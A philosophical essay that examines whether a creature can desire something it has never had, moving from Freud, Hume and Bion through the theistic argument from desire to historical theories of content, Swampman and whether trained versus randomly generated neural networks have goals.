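To some extent the two sides mean different things by "satisfaction". Butler and Hume mean the gratification of an appetite, which requires that the appetite already exist. Freud means the end of a bodily need, which can happen to a creature that desires nothing.

Suppose a woman has been working all morning in a stuffy room and has grown slow and dull without noticing. A colleague opens the window for reasons of his own, and within a few minutes she feels much better. The fresh air met a need, and she felt the relief, but it did not gratify a desire, because she had no desire for fresh air. The next morning she opens the window herself. This is Freud's sequence, without the hallucination, and Butler's argument does not rule it out. But a desire for fresh air need not begin this way, since someone else might have felt stifled from the start and gone straight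 to the window.

Freud's wish, an impulse to bring back a remembered experience, is very close to the second of Hume's two kinds of desire, which takes an earlier pleasure as its object. Hume agrees that nobody desires a pleasure in this way until they have had it. He and Freud differ over what happens before the first feed. Hume thinks the infant's hunger is already aimed at eating, whereas Freud thinks it is only a disturbance that the infant discharges by kicking. Neither cites an observation of a newborn. Hume says that everyone acknowledges appetites like this hunger, and Freud reasons backwards from dreams.

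### How the first satisfaction could happen

If every desire needs an earlier satisfaction, and every satisfaction gratifies a desire that already existed, then no creature whose life has a beginning could ever desire anything. Its first desire would need an earlier satisfaction, which would need a still earlier desire, so it would not be the first. Iwata finds a version of this regress in the *Philebus* and avoids it by positing a memory from before birth.

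Butler would deny that every desire needs an earlier satisfaction. The personal-history version requires denying that every satisfaction gratifies a desire, and Freud does deny this. His position is not absurd. Hume remarks elsewhere in the *Treatise* that the mind has to begin somewhere, and he counts bodily pains and pleasures among the impressions that arise without any earlier perception. If he is right, a first relief from hunger is no stranger than a first sight of red. It is harder to explain how a creature gets the right thing when it is not trying to get it.

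#### Reflex

A baby sucks at whatever touches its lips. Sometimes this brings milk, which eases its hunger. Newborn rats probably first drink water in much the same way. Hobbes allows for something similar when he says that nutrition and excretion, like the pulse, need no help from the imagination.

This is the best answer available for milk, but it covers very few objects, because we have no reflexes that get us things like oysters or praise. It is also open to dispute about where reflex ends and appetite begins. If the baby sucks harder when hungry, stops when full, and searches for the nipple when it slips out, Butler could fairly say that this is the appetite he had in mind. The defender therefore needs the early behaviour to be quite rigid.

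#### Accident

Accidents can supply a wider range of things. A toddler who falls into a paddling pool on a hot day gets cool without having wanted to, and may well want the pool from then on. But accidents are an unreliable way to meet urgent needs, since a newborn mammal that had to find milk by luck would usually starve.

Children also bring about many of their own lucky discoveries. They pull open cupboards and put what they find in their mouths, which is Hobbes's tasting and trying. If they do this because they want to find out what things are like, the discovery came from a desire, and the regress starts again with the first act of curiosity. So a defender of the prior-satisfaction view has to say that the earliest exploring is aimless, and that children come to want to explore because it has turned out well. This is believable of a baby waving its arms, but less believable of a child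 who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach a cupboard she has never seen inside.

#### A caregiver

Freud's own answer is that somebody else feeds the baby. This explains why the milk arrives when the baby needs it, which luck does not. But the baby still needs a reflex to suck and swallow. The answer also cannot explain how animals in general come to have desires, because most fish and reptiles grow up without parental care.

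The caregiver's desires raise the same problem. A woman with her first baby wants to look after it, although looking after a baby of her own has never satisfied her before. Hume thought that tenderness towards offspring, in all animals, could commonly outweigh the strongest motives of self-love. On the personal-history version, she must either want to feed the baby as a means to something familiar, such as quiet, or have started feeding it on advice and come to want to afterwards. A desire for quiet doesn't explain why she gets up to check on a baby that is sleeping peacefully, though it may fully explain why she feeds a crying one at four in the morning.

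The regress does not refute the personal-history version, because reflexes, accidents and caregivers can account for many first satisfactions. But a newborn's first satisfactions depend on reflexes, which are inborn tendencies that happen to be directed at the right things. A defender who accepts that newborns inherit such tendencies needs to explain why they could not also inherit a desire.

### An inborn expectation of the breast

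Some of Freud's successors thought that infants inherit some knowledge of what they desire. Susan Isaacs, a British psychoanalyst, argued in *The Nature and Function of Phantasy* (1948) that an infant's earliest phantasies, meaning unconscious mental images of what its instincts aim at, need no prior experience. In her view, an infant can have a phantasy of biting something to pieces without first learning what biting does, because that knowledge is part of the impulse. By the same reasoning, the urge to suck would already include a phantasy of something to suck.

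Wilfred Bion, in *A Theory of Thinking* (1962), proposed that infants are born with a "preconception" of the breast, a readiness akin to expecting it. When the real breast comes and matches this preconception, the infant forms a conception of the breast. When it does not come, an infant who can bear the frustration begins to think. This reverses Freud's order, since the expectation exists before the first feed. Freud had left some room for this view in a passage he added to a later edition of *The Interpretation of Dreams*, where he hoped that the study of dreams would reveal what is innate in the human mind.

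If Bion is right, defenders of the personal-history version lose their best reason for denying that a newborn's hunger has an object. The ancestral version would still be defensible, provided that the expectation comes from generations of infants who found a breast. But expecting something is not enough for desiring it, since people expect many things they would rather avoid. Bion therefore also needs the hunger, and some connection between it and the expectation.

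It is also unclear how much content the expectation has. Bion compared it to Kant's "empty thought", which has no content until experience supplies some. A lock fits its key without expecting it, and a sucking reflex may fit the breast in the same way. A baby that had never fed would show more than this kind of fit if it kept changing its approach until it found the breast, and ignored other things that were just as easy to suck. Bion drew his theory largely from work with psychotic adults, who could not report what they had expected before their first feed.

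## The argument that a natural desire shows its object exists

If Bion was right that infants are born expecting a breast, somebody who had never seen a mother could learn something about mothers by studying newborns. The existence version extends this reasoning to all natural desires, on the premise that they occur only where something exists that can satisfy them. Most of its defenders have been Christians, who argue that people long for something this life can't give them, so it must exist elsewhere. Solas' *A Beginner's Guide to the Theistic Argument from Desire* lists Boethius, Blaise Pascal, Thomas Chalmers and G. K. Chesterton among those who argued this way before C. S. Lewis.

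### Aquinas on happiness

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, wanted to show that people cannot be completely happy in this life. In the chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles* translated in *Of God and His Creatures*, he points out that illness and bad luck can strike anyone, and that the more people understand, the more they want to understand. He then argues:

1. Nature does nothing in vain.
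2. A natural desire that could never be fulfilled would be in vain.
3. So every natural desire can be fulfilled.
4. People naturally desire complete happiness, and cannot have it in this life.
5. So this desire must be fulfilled after this life.

The conclusion is too strong, because it follows at most that the desire *can* be fulfilled after this life. Most acorns never become oaks, and nobody who believes in natural purposes concludes from this that acorns have no purpose.

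The first step, that nature does nothing in vain, comes from Aristotle. Aquinas could rely on it because he had argued earlier in the same work that God exists and governs nature. Someone using the argument to prove that God exists cannot assume this, and without it there is little reason to accept the principle. The human appendix looks like an exception. Peter S. Williams, who defends Lewis, words the principle so that it only has to cover natural human desires. This avoids the problem of the appendix, but the principle then has to rest on evidence about desires alone.

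Aquinas knew that Aristotle had accepted less than complete happiness, and had called people happy if they were happy "for men". He replied that animals stop wanting once they have what they naturally seek, and that human beings, who are superior to animals, must reach their goal at least as fully. But animals may be contented because they want so little.

### Lewis's man on a raft

In a passage from *Mere Christianity* that Kreeft quotes in *The Argument from Desire*, Lewis observes that babies feel hunger and there is food, and that ducklings want to swim and there is water. He thinks that if he has a desire nothing in this world can satisfy, he was most likely made for another world.

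Lewis had a particular desire in mind, which he called Joy. Holyer (1988), in *The Argument from Desire*, explains that Joy is an intense longing for something out of reach, and that Lewis found the longing itself more desirable than any other satisfaction. Music or a landscape can set it off, but Lewis found that getting more of either did not satisfy it.

In the sermon *The Weight of Glory*, Lewis imagines a man starving on a raft in the Atlantic. The man's hunger does not prove that he will get any bread, but Lewis thinks it does prove that he belongs to a species that eats and that he lives in a world where there are things to eat. Similarly, Lewis says his own desire for paradise does not prove that he will enjoy it, but is "a pretty good indication" that it exists and that some people will.

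Lewis claims that something exists that can satisfy a natural desire, but he does not claim that the person who has the desire has ever been satisfied. He must reject the view that people can want only what has already satisfied them, because he describes Joy as a desire for something that has never appeared in our experience.

Lewis concedes that a schoolboy learning Greek grammar cannot yet look forward to enjoying Sophocles. The boy works at first for marks or to avoid punishment, and comes to want the poetry for its own sake only as he begins to be able to read it. But if he already loves Shelley, Lewis says, he already has the desire that Greek will satisfy, though it is attached to something else. Lewis thinks people have a desire for heaven in much the same way, and mistake it for a desire for beauty or for their own past. By the test used earlier for the child and the mango, the boy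 is a doubtful example of desire without prior satisfaction. If Shelley would do just as well as Sophocles, the boy wanted good poetry, which he has already enjoyed.

Commentators disagree about whether Lewis meant any of this as a proof. Holyer says he never presented it as a philosophical argument, and an essay on the website Lewisiana argues that there is no Lewisian argument from desire at all. According to Donald T. Williams in *Made for Another World*, Joy kept Lewis from being comfortable as an atheist but did not by itself convert him. He came to see it as a signpost only afterwards.

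### Kreeft's two kinds of desire

Peter Kreeft, a Catholic philosopher, means the argument as a proof. His first premise is that every natural, innate desire corresponds to a real object that can satisfy it. His second is that people have a desire that nothing in time or on earth can satisfy. He concludes that there is something beyond time and earth that can satisfy it, which he says people call God.

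Since people also want things that do not exist, Kreeft has to divide desires into natural ones, such as those for food, sleep, knowledge, friendship and beauty, and artificial ones, such as those for sports cars, political office, the land of Oz and the power to fly like Superman. He gives three ways to tell them apart. People generally recognise a state of lacking what they naturally desire, such as sleeplessness, but there is no "Ozlessness". Natural desires come from within, while artificial ones come from society, advertising or fiction. Everyone has the natural desires, while the artificial ones vary.

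None of these tests depends on whether the object exists, so Kreeft has avoided making his premise true by definition. But the tests do not sort desires as he needs them to. Critics including Gregory Bassham have asked about the wishes to stay young, to know the future and to have magical powers. The wish to stay young passes all three tests about as well as the desire for beauty does, because it is very widespread, people hardly need advertising to feel it, and "ageing" is a familiar word for what happens when it goes unfulfilled.

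### Scotus's objection

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan theologian born shortly before Aquinas died, asked whether reason alone could show that the dead will rise. He believed on faith that they would. One argument he rejects in *Philosophical Writings* is that a natural desire cannot be in vain, that people naturally desire to live for ever, and that it must therefore be possible to fulfil this desire. The evidence offered for the desire is that people naturally shun death.

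Scotus distinguishes two senses of "natural desire". In the strict sense, it is an inclination built into a thing's nature, whether or not the thing is conscious of it. But nobody can show that human nature is inclined towards eternal life without first showing that it is capable of eternal life, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. In a looser sense, a natural desire is a conscious desire that agrees with such an inclination. This sense doesn't help the argument, because the inclination still has to be established first.

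Scotus considers the reply that a desire may be natural if everyone has it as soon as they think of the object. He answers that everyone might be mistaken about the object. If people all want to live for ever because they wrongly suppose that they could, the fact that they all want it shows only that they have all made the same mistake.

Scotus's objection is good, and it applies to Kreeft as well as to Aquinas. Scotus grants for the sake of argument that natural desires can be fulfilled, but he points out that the more that follows from calling a desire "natural," the harder it is to know that a given desire is natural.

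Scotus adds that animals also shun death, so the argument would prove them immortal too. Aquinas had argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that only people can desire to exist always, because they can think about existence without any limit of time, whereas animals know only the here and now. This distinguishes people from animals, but it makes the desire depend on a thought, so Scotus's question about whether that thought is mistaken still applies.

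### What hunger proves

John Beversluis, whose *C. S. Lewis and the Search for Rational Religion* (1985) gave the argument its name, makes a similar point against Lewis. He argues that Lewis could not have known that every natural desire has a real object unless he already knew that Joy has one. The same objection applies to Kreeft's first premise. Kreeft replies that we know all humans are mortal without having checked them all, because we understand that having an animal body involves mortality. The comparison fails because we can explain how bodies wear out, but Kreeft does not similarly explain how a desire guarantees that its object exists. Wanting something is not enough to guarantee that it exists, since people can want to visit Oz. Even Meynell, replying to Beversluis's book in *An Attack on C. S. Lewis*, concedes that the argument from desire fails.

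Beversluis also denies that hunger proves there is food, because people know that food exists from having found some. Holyer accepts this and the criticism of the deductive argument, and proposes an inductive argument instead. We know from experience that food satisfies hunger and that there are things that satisfy the other natural desires, so something probably satisfies Joy too. Holyer also adopts Lewis's qualification that the rule is about types. For each type of natural desire there is a type of thing that satisfies it, even if some people never get any, as when people starve.

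Victor Reppert, a philosopher sympathetic to Lewis, thinks Beversluis goes too far. In *The Bayesian Argument from Desire* (2009), he imagines biologists finding a creature that has sexual desires but reproduces asexually. He says they would be astonished and would take the desires as evidence that sex was at least possible for the creature, or else of some biological use.

Several species of whiptail lizard in North America are close to this creature. They consist entirely of females, which lay fertile eggs without mating. In captivity, one female often mounts another much as a male of a related species would, which makes the mounted lizard more likely to lay eggs. Biologists explain this behaviour by the lizards' descent from species with two sexes. Reppert is therefore right that an unexplained desire can be evidence. But in this case it is evidence of the lizards' ancestry and of the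 desire's usefulness, not of males, which these species do not have.

### How the examples were chosen

The inductive argument generalizes from a poor sample. The usual list of natural desires consists mostly of desires for things that people need, and a species that needed something that didn't exist would have died out. Most of the things desired on such a list will therefore exist, whether or not people also have natural desires for things that don't.

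Desires that would be exceptions also tend to get left off the list. Holyer considers the desire for perfection, a possible exception because there seems to be no perfect society or perfect cantata. He suggests that it is not a separate type of desire, because wanting a perfect meal is just wanting a meal that completely satisfies one's hunger. That's reasonable, but Joy could likewise be just the wish that friendship, beauty and the rest were better and lasted longer. Holyer answers that people who pay attention to Joy find it distinct. He also says that if it were a wish for complete happiness, that might still require a God.

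He replies more generally that exceptions would weaken an inductive argument without destroying it, and that so many desires fit the rule that the argument would keep some force. This would be persuasive if someone had collected the desires without knowing which could be satisfied. Because no one did, adding thirst and sleepiness to hunger gives the argument little extra support.

*A Critique of ‘The Argument from Desire’*, a blog essay, objects that the familiar satisfiers are all physical things or processes, so if the pattern holds, whatever satisfies the mysterious desire should be physical too. "Physical" is a strange word for knowledge or beauty. But the essay is right that all the familiar satisfiers are available in this world, and the argument uses them to infer that something outside it exists.

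### Whether people have the desire

The second premise depends on people's reports about themselves, and some people report no such longing. Kreeft says that anyone who claims to be perfectly happy is close to idiocy or dishonesty. Donald Williams, in a comment on Reppert's post, calls the denial a smokescreen. If no report could count against the premise, reports do not support it much either. Another commenter gives a better reply, that having five fingers on each hand is natural even though some people have fewer. On this view, a desire can be natural without being universal, but then Kreeft has to give up universality as one of his three tests.

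A desire can also be fulfilled without the person feeling satisfied. Lewis examined the things that aroused Joy and found that none of them satisfied it. Beversluis replies that a man who is hungry again four hours after breakfast still wanted food at breakfast. Holyer thinks this misreads Lewis, who claimed only that earthly things satisfy some desires but do nothing to satisfy this one. But Lewis was judging by whether he felt satisfied. An athlete can win the gold medal she always wanted and feel flat the next morning, although her desire is fulfilled. Similarly, people may have got what they wanted from the music but not kept the feeling of having got it.

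### What natural selection supports

Natural selection can explain why Lewis's rule works as well as it does, without assuming that anyone designed people's desires. An inherited desire tends to spread if the creatures that have it and act on it leave more descendants than those that don't. Hunger helps a creature mainly by getting it to eat. So the hunger of the man on the raft is good evidence that his ancestors ate, and Lewis is right that the man belongs to a species that eats.

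This kind of explanation does not work for the desire for paradise. If people reach paradise, they do so after they have finished having children, so reaching it could not have helped the desire to spread.

In other cases, acting on a desire aids survival even though nobody gets what they want. A mother may want her children never to come to any harm. All children get hurt, but because she tries to protect hers, they are more likely to survive than the children of someone who doesn't mind, and so selection favours her desire.

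Erik Wielenberg, in *God and the Reach of Reason* (2008), applies this to Joy. He suggests that people whom earthly things never fully satisfy will keep striving, which may have been more useful to our ancestors than contentment. Reppert thinks instead that desires that do nothing directly for survival should give way to desires for food, shelter and power, though he allows that Joy might be a by-product of something useful. There is no good evidence for either account, and nobody has shown that people who felt Joy had more children. But Wielenberg's suggestion only has to be possible to count against Kreeft's argument, because then a natural desire could exist without a satisfier.

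#### Eggs that no bird could lay

Experiments on birds show that an animal can prefer an artificial object to anything in the environment that produced its preference. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, described some in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). When an oystercatcher could choose among an egg of the normal size, a herring gull's egg, and an artificial egg twice as long as the gull's, it usually chose the artificial one, which was larger than any egg an oystercatcher could lay. Herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on a parent's bill, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of the parent's head. An artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one is called a supernormal stimulus.

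A likely explanation is that selection gave oystercatchers a preference for larger eggs without an upper limit, because there were no giant eggs in their nests. The preference did no harm, and it may have helped if larger eggs were healthier. Whether the bird wants a big egg or its own egg depends on how the history of selection determines what a desire is for. Its choice may also be too automatic to count as a desire at all.

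Holyer's version of the rule is consistent with these experiments. Oystercatchers want eggs, eggs exist, and a bird that is never offered a giant egg sits quietly on its own eggs, so this natural desire has something that satisfies it. But the experiments do show that what a creature would most prefer may never have existed in its ancestors' world. If people's taste for beauty or comfort is open-ended in the same way, they could keep imagining something better than what they have, and no perfect object would be needed to explain why.

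#### The wish never to die

Holyer names the desire for immortality as a possible exception to his rule. It is hard to use as a counterexample because the two sides disagree about whether anything satisfies it. A Christian will say that something does. But Aquinas himself holds that people naturally shrink from death and have to die anyway, so the wish not to die at all goes unfulfilled even if there is an afterlife. A defender would have to say that what people really want is to be alive, and that dying first does not matter.

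Scotus's account of the wish to live for ever fits natural selection well. He says that if someone shuns death now, she loves life now, and that this is true at any moment. It doesn't follow that she wants to live for an infinite time. An animal that wanted to avoid death on each occasion would do just as well as one that wanted to live for ever, and it would not need any idea of eternity. Its desire to avoid death can be fulfilled on each occasion, and is fulfilled on all but the last.

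People can go further because they know there will be a last occasion. The blog essay argues that the wish for immortality comes only after a person has learned about death, and is therefore not innate. This may be true, but it sets a very strict standard for "innate", since sexual desire also comes late and nobody thinks it artificial. It also creates a problem for the defender. If a wish that depends on ideas can be natural, then the wish to stay young is a natural desire that nothing in this world seems to satisfy. If it can't, a longing for heaven probably isn't natural either.

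### The argument as a matter of probability

Reppert thinks the best form of the argument says only that the desire makes its satisfier more probable. By Bayes' theorem, which gives the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

P(S | D) = P(S) × P(D | S) / [P(S) × P(D | S) + P(not S) × P(D | not S)]

where S is the claim that the satisfier exists and D is the fact that people have the desire.

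Suppose someone gives S a probability of 0.10 before considering the desire. She thinks people have a 0.6 chance of having this desire if the satisfier exists and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. Her new probability for S is (0.10 × 0.6) / (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.3), or about 0.18. Her confidence has nearly doubled, but she still thinks S is probably false. If she thinks the desire is equally likely either way, she stays at 0.10. If she thinks it is twice as likely without the satisfier, perhaps because people who already had what they longed for would stop longing, she drops to about 0.05.

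Reppert uses figures more favorable to the argument. He starts with a probability of 0.5 that God exists, puts the chance of the desire at 0.9 if God exists, and puts its overall chance at 0.7, which implies 0.5 if God does not exist. The desire then raises the probability that God exists to about 0.64. Reppert is not supremely confident in the argument, and he accepts that a reader who starts at one in a thousand will end below two in a thousand.

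This form avoids most of the earlier objections because it doesn't need a universal rule and is compatible with the possibility that evolution might have produced the desire anyway. But its strength depends on the two likelihoods, which are very hard to estimate. Nobody can compare worlds that have a heaven with worlds that lack one, and the longing is not very precise evidence, since people can describe it as a wish for God, for beauty or for their own childhood.

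Another difficulty with the 0.6 is that a thing's existence does not by itself make anyone want it. There may be a wonderful fruit on some distant planet, but nobody on earth craves it. For food, the connection between the thing and the desire is that people's ancestors ate. For heaven, Reppert supplies a connection by supposing that God gave people the desire in order to draw them to himself. If so, the desire is to be expected. But this claim is more specific than the claim that something exists which would satisfy the desire, so its initial probability cannot be higher and is presumably lower. Someone who gives a satisfier of some kind a probability of 0.10 might give this claim only 0.05, and the same likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3 would then raise it to just under 0.10.

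## Whether past satisfaction fixes what a desire is for

People who feel the longing Lewis called Joy disagree about what it is for. If some of them are mistaken, something other than their opinion must determine what it is for. The same problem arises with simpler desires. When a thirsty rat heads for a dish of water, what makes its desire a desire for water rather than for something cool, wet or shiny? Philosophers call this the question of content.

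Some philosophers think the past determines what a desire is for. That would supply the missing premise in the argument that a desire requires prior satisfaction, either in the creature's own life or at least in its ancestors' lives. A creature without the right past would have states that weren't for anything in particular, and such states would hardly be desires.

### Russell and the punch in the stomach

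Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), tried to say what an animal wants without guessing at what goes on in its mind. A hungry animal moves about, sniffs and searches until it eats, and then it may lie down and sleep. Russell calls such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle. The cycle's "purpose" is the result that ends it and leaves the animal quiet for a while, and the animal desires that result for as long as the cycle lasts. The animal need not have the result in mind. A bird building its first nest can't foresee the chicks, so Russell thinks an impulse pushes it through each step.

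On this account, a creature can desire what has never satisfied it. A newborn's first hunger is for food if food will end it. Past satisfaction matters only for knowing what one wants, since "only experience can show what causes a discomfort to cease". Russell adds that people with little sexual experience often mistake the object of their desire. Similarly, someone whose lover has left may want revenge but be too proud to admit it, decide to travel round the world instead, and find the travelling disappointing.

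Ludwig Wittgenstein objected, in the notes that became *Philosophical Remarks*, that Russell's theory makes the wrong things count as desired. Suppose he wants an apple, and somebody punches him in the stomach so hard that he loses his appetite. On that theory, Wittgenstein says, he wanted the punch all along.

Russell could reply that he counts only results that the movements tend to cause, and reaching for an apple does not tend to cause punches. But a hungry baby that nobody feeds may cry until it falls asleep from exhaustion. Such crying tends to cause sleep, which brings quiet, but the baby wanted milk.

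Russell had noticed a similar problem himself. An animal that falls off a cliff may struggle until the fall kills it and then lie still, but nobody would say that it wanted to hit the ground. He says this is partly because the fall is mechanical and partly because an animal that survives such a fall tends not to repeat it.

J. T. Whyte developed something like that last remark into a theory in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991). Roughly, a desire is for whatever would normally both end it and reinforce the behaviour that led to its ending, making the creature more likely to behave that way when it next has the desire. The punch ends Wittgenstein's appetite but does not encourage him to return to where he was punched. Likewise, milk reinforces a hungry baby's crying, but exhaustion presumably does not.

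Whyte needs the word "normally" to exclude two cases. The athlete tricked into believing she has won a gold medal stops wanting one, and the trick reinforces her training as well as a real medal would. The skier who never learns that it snowed gets what she wanted, but this has no effect on her. "Normal" can't mean "usual", because most people who want an Olympic gold medal never win one. Whyte also can't say that circumstances are normal when the person gets what she wants and knows it. He had already explained what beliefs are about in terms of desires, on the theory that a belief is true if acting on it would get the believer what she wants. Explaining desires in terms of what people know would therefore be circular.

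Whyte's theory also does not fit some desires. A dying man may want his sister to have his house, but he will be dead when she gets it, so her getting it cannot reinforce his behaviour. A drug that abolished thirst would end the desire and encourage the creature to take more of the drug, yet thirst is not a desire for the drug. A natural explanation is that thirst is a desire to drink because it evolved by getting animals to drink. If that is what makes drinking the normal outcome, then the theory depends on history after all.

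### Millikan and Dretske on history

Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* why we can't avoid appealing to history by saying that a mental state is about whatever causes it. In poor light, a horse may set off the same brain state as a dog. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about dogs or badly lit horses, and nobody could ever mistake a horse for a dog. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The proposal is even worse for desires, because thirst is a desire for water but is usually caused by a lack of it.

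Ruth Millikan's answer, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), looks to effects instead. Applied to thirst, it goes like this:

1. A part or state of a creature has the function of doing whatever earlier ones of its type did that explains why the type has survived. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but animals still have hearts because hearts pumped.
2. Thirst made ancestral animals drink, and the ones that drank lived to have young.
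3. So thirst has the function of getting the creature to drink.
4. A desire is for what it has the function of bringing about.

Something can have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan's example is sperm, nearly all of which fail to fertilise an egg. So most ancestral desires could have gone unfulfilled, as long as the fulfilment of some explains why creatures still have such desires.

This is a much better argument for the ancestral version than the earlier ones. It requires fulfilment but not felt satisfaction, and it lets a newborn's thirst have an object before the first drink. But the second step doesn't settle which effect of drinking thirst is for. Drinking restored the animals' body fluids, which kept them alive, which let them have offspring, and all of this helps explain why thirst survived. If all these effects counted, thirst would also be a desire for survival and offspring.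 A defender can say that thirst has fulfilled its own function once the animal has drunk, and that other parts of the body produce the later effects. This sounds right for thirst, though it is less clear where the function of a desire for friendship ends.

Fred Dretske's theory relies on the individual's own learning instead of its ancestry. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at some pellets, they taste good, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state correlates with red pellets, and for Dretske this makes the state a thought that there are red pellets in front of the bird.

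Dretske's account of desire in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is subtler than the personal-history version. On his view, a basic desire for water is an internal condition that makes water reinforcing. A rat could be in that condition before it had ever drunk, so its first thirst may well be for water. But the desire can't explain anything the rat does to get water, such as going to the dish, until water has reinforced that behavior.

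Daniel Dennett asked why learning should be essential when evolution or design could set up the same connections. Butlin replies that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. That is a good reason to require more than a link between an inner state and an output. But neither a thermostat nor a gilia tries another method when the usual one fails, so one could exclude them by their current behaviour alone.

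### Schroeder on rewards

Of these theories, Timothy Schroeder's from the first section, that desires drive reward-based learning, is the easiest to misread as a claim about the past. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* sets out a version in which a creature desires something if it is disposed to produce a learning signal when it represents that thing as having come about. A creature can have this disposition without ever having produced such a signal, just as a glass can be fragile without ever having broken.

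Mtshali (2018), in *On The Nature and Rationality of Desire*, words the theory differently, saying that an organism desires a thing if the thing results in the release of dopamine and then in the repetition of the action that led to it. Read literally, this means that nobody desires a thing until they have had it and repeated the action that led to it, which is the personal-history version again. But Mtshali also says that a person who can't afford a concert may still want to go, which fits the dispositional wording better.

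Tan uses a study of hospitalized heroin addicts to separate reward from pleasure. The addicts would press a lever three thousand times in forty-five minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless, but they would not do so for salt water. If Tan is right, felt satisfaction is not what makes something a reward. But the addicts had enjoyed opiates many times before, so the study can't show that something can become a reward without ever having given pleasure.

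Schroeder's theory explains what makes a state a desire, but the creature has to represent water to want it, and the theory doesn't explain what makes that representation one of water. Tan turns to a theory like Millikan's to explain this.

### A duplicate with no past

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, which philosophers call Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would. Suppose it is thirsty. It goes into Davidson's kitchen, finds that the tap isn't working, and takes a bottle of water from the fridge.

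By Russell's definition, Swampman wants a drink. Schroeder can agree if Swampman's brain states represent anything. On Millikan's theory, Swampman wants nothing because its thirst does not descend from earlier thirst, and she accepts this conclusion in *On Swampkinds* (1996). Davidson also thought that Swampman would have no thoughts, and Butlin holds that it would not immediately be an agent.

Millikan replies that her theory is about what desires actually are, much as chemists have a theory of what water is. Chemists needn't worry that someone can describe a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O. Her reply seems fair, because Swampman refutes the claim that every conceivable desire has a past, which she never made.

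Her theory still has to explain behaviour at least as well as its rivals do, and the kitchen example is a problem for it. Davidson would go from the tap to the fridge because he wanted a drink and either would have provided one. That explanation seems just as good for Swampman. Davidson's past explains why his brain works in this way, whereas Swampman's does so by luck. Dretske called the events that set up a disposition its structuring cause. One can agree that Davidson and Swampman differ in their structuring causes and still think that they want the same thing.

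Nicholas Shea (2018) suggested a compromise, which Landau and Keren find useful for thinking about artificial systems. On his view, a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but they acquire some as it interacts with the world, gets feedback and builds up a record of success. So Swampman can go to the fridge for a drink only once the bottle has quenched its thirst. This resembles Freud's account of the baby, except that the baby got its first feed by reflex, whereas Swampman's first trip to the fridge was as flexible as any later one. It is hard to believe that only the later trips come from a desire for a drink.

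### Wanting to go to Mars

Unlike Swampman, the imagined duplicate of a person created by lightning, a woman who wants to visit Mars has an evolutionary history. But none of her ancestors had this desire, so its past satisfaction can't explain what it is for.

Millikan's theory allows desires to have new contents. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the flowers. The dance has a definite content even if no earlier bee has been to those flowers, because it follows the same rule connecting angles with directions that led earlier bees to nectar. Similarly, the woman builds her desire from ideas she already has, of visiting and of Mars. People have long combined ideas like this, and wanting to visit a river or a cousin sometimes led to a visit that did them good. So her desire has the function of getting her to Mars, even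 though no desire has ever gotten anyone there.

A desire can be for something that has never been achieved and never could be, as when geometers wanted to square the circle with compass and straightedge. Similarly, a machine that prints addresses on envelopes may print one on a street that doesn't exist, and the letter is still supposed to go to that address.

But the ancestral version requires the past satisfaction of "such desires", and on this answer that has to mean any desires that the same mechanism produced. This is much too wide by the test of the biscuit and the mango, since the woman would not be content with a cousin or a river. The ancestral version is false if "such desires" covers only desires for the thing she actually wants. The wider reading may be true, but it rules out hardly anything that a human being could want.

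The other theories explain this case with varying success. Dretske allows people to derive desires from beliefs, so the woman might want to go to Mars because she expects an adventure and has enjoyed adventures before. This explanation fails if she turns down every other adventure. Russell would have to wait and see whether Mars ended her restlessness, but she might land there, feel as restless as ever, and still have got exactly what she wanted. Schroeder's theory has the least trouble, because the woman can already think of herself as being on Mars, and the theory requires only that being there would count as a reward for her.

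### Two identical networks

With neural networks, we can ask the question Swampman raises without imagining a creature formed by chance in a swamp. A network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

Butlin uses a historical theory to distinguish two kinds of training. In supervised learning, the program produces an answer and then receives the correct one. AlexNet learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories this way. In reinforcement learning, the program's actions affect the situation it faces next, and it receives a reward but no correct answer. A program called DQN learned to play Atari games this way, with the score as its reward.

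AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. It has an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. But Butlin points out that AlexNet isn't trying to achieve anything. DQN differs because its learning takes account of what its actions lead to. When a move scores nothing but puts the program in a position to score later, the learning process gradually gives that move credit for the later points. Butlin concludes that both programs have parts with functions, as an animal does, but that only DQN has a goal. It keeps the goal even if the engineers stop its training.

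Butlin then imagines using supervised learning to train a third program to copy DQN's moves. This program may play just as well as DQN, but he denies that it is an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to the outcomes of the moves.

Suppose engineers train a network by reinforcement learning to play a game, and a random number generator happens to produce another network with exactly the same weights. On Butlin's view, only the trained network has a goal. Yet the two will make the same move in every position, and examining their files could not show which one was trained. An ordinary copy of the trained network differs from the randomly generated one, since the engineers made it because of what the original could do, and it arguably inherits the original's history.

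Butlin looks to the past because AlexNet and DQN both do little reasoning before they respond, so theories based on what a system does in the moment seem unable to distinguish them. But the two also differ in the present, because DQN's moves steer the game towards a high score from many different positions, while AlexNet's labels don't steer anything. The mimic and the chance network steer as well as DQN does, so a theory based on dispositions can group them with DQN and exclude AlexNet.

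Networks without a training history may actually exist. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote the weights of game-playing networks from scratch. If the report is right, those networks play without ever having received a reward. But they did not arise by chance, and a defender of historical theories can say that they get their functions from their designer, as a corkscrew does.

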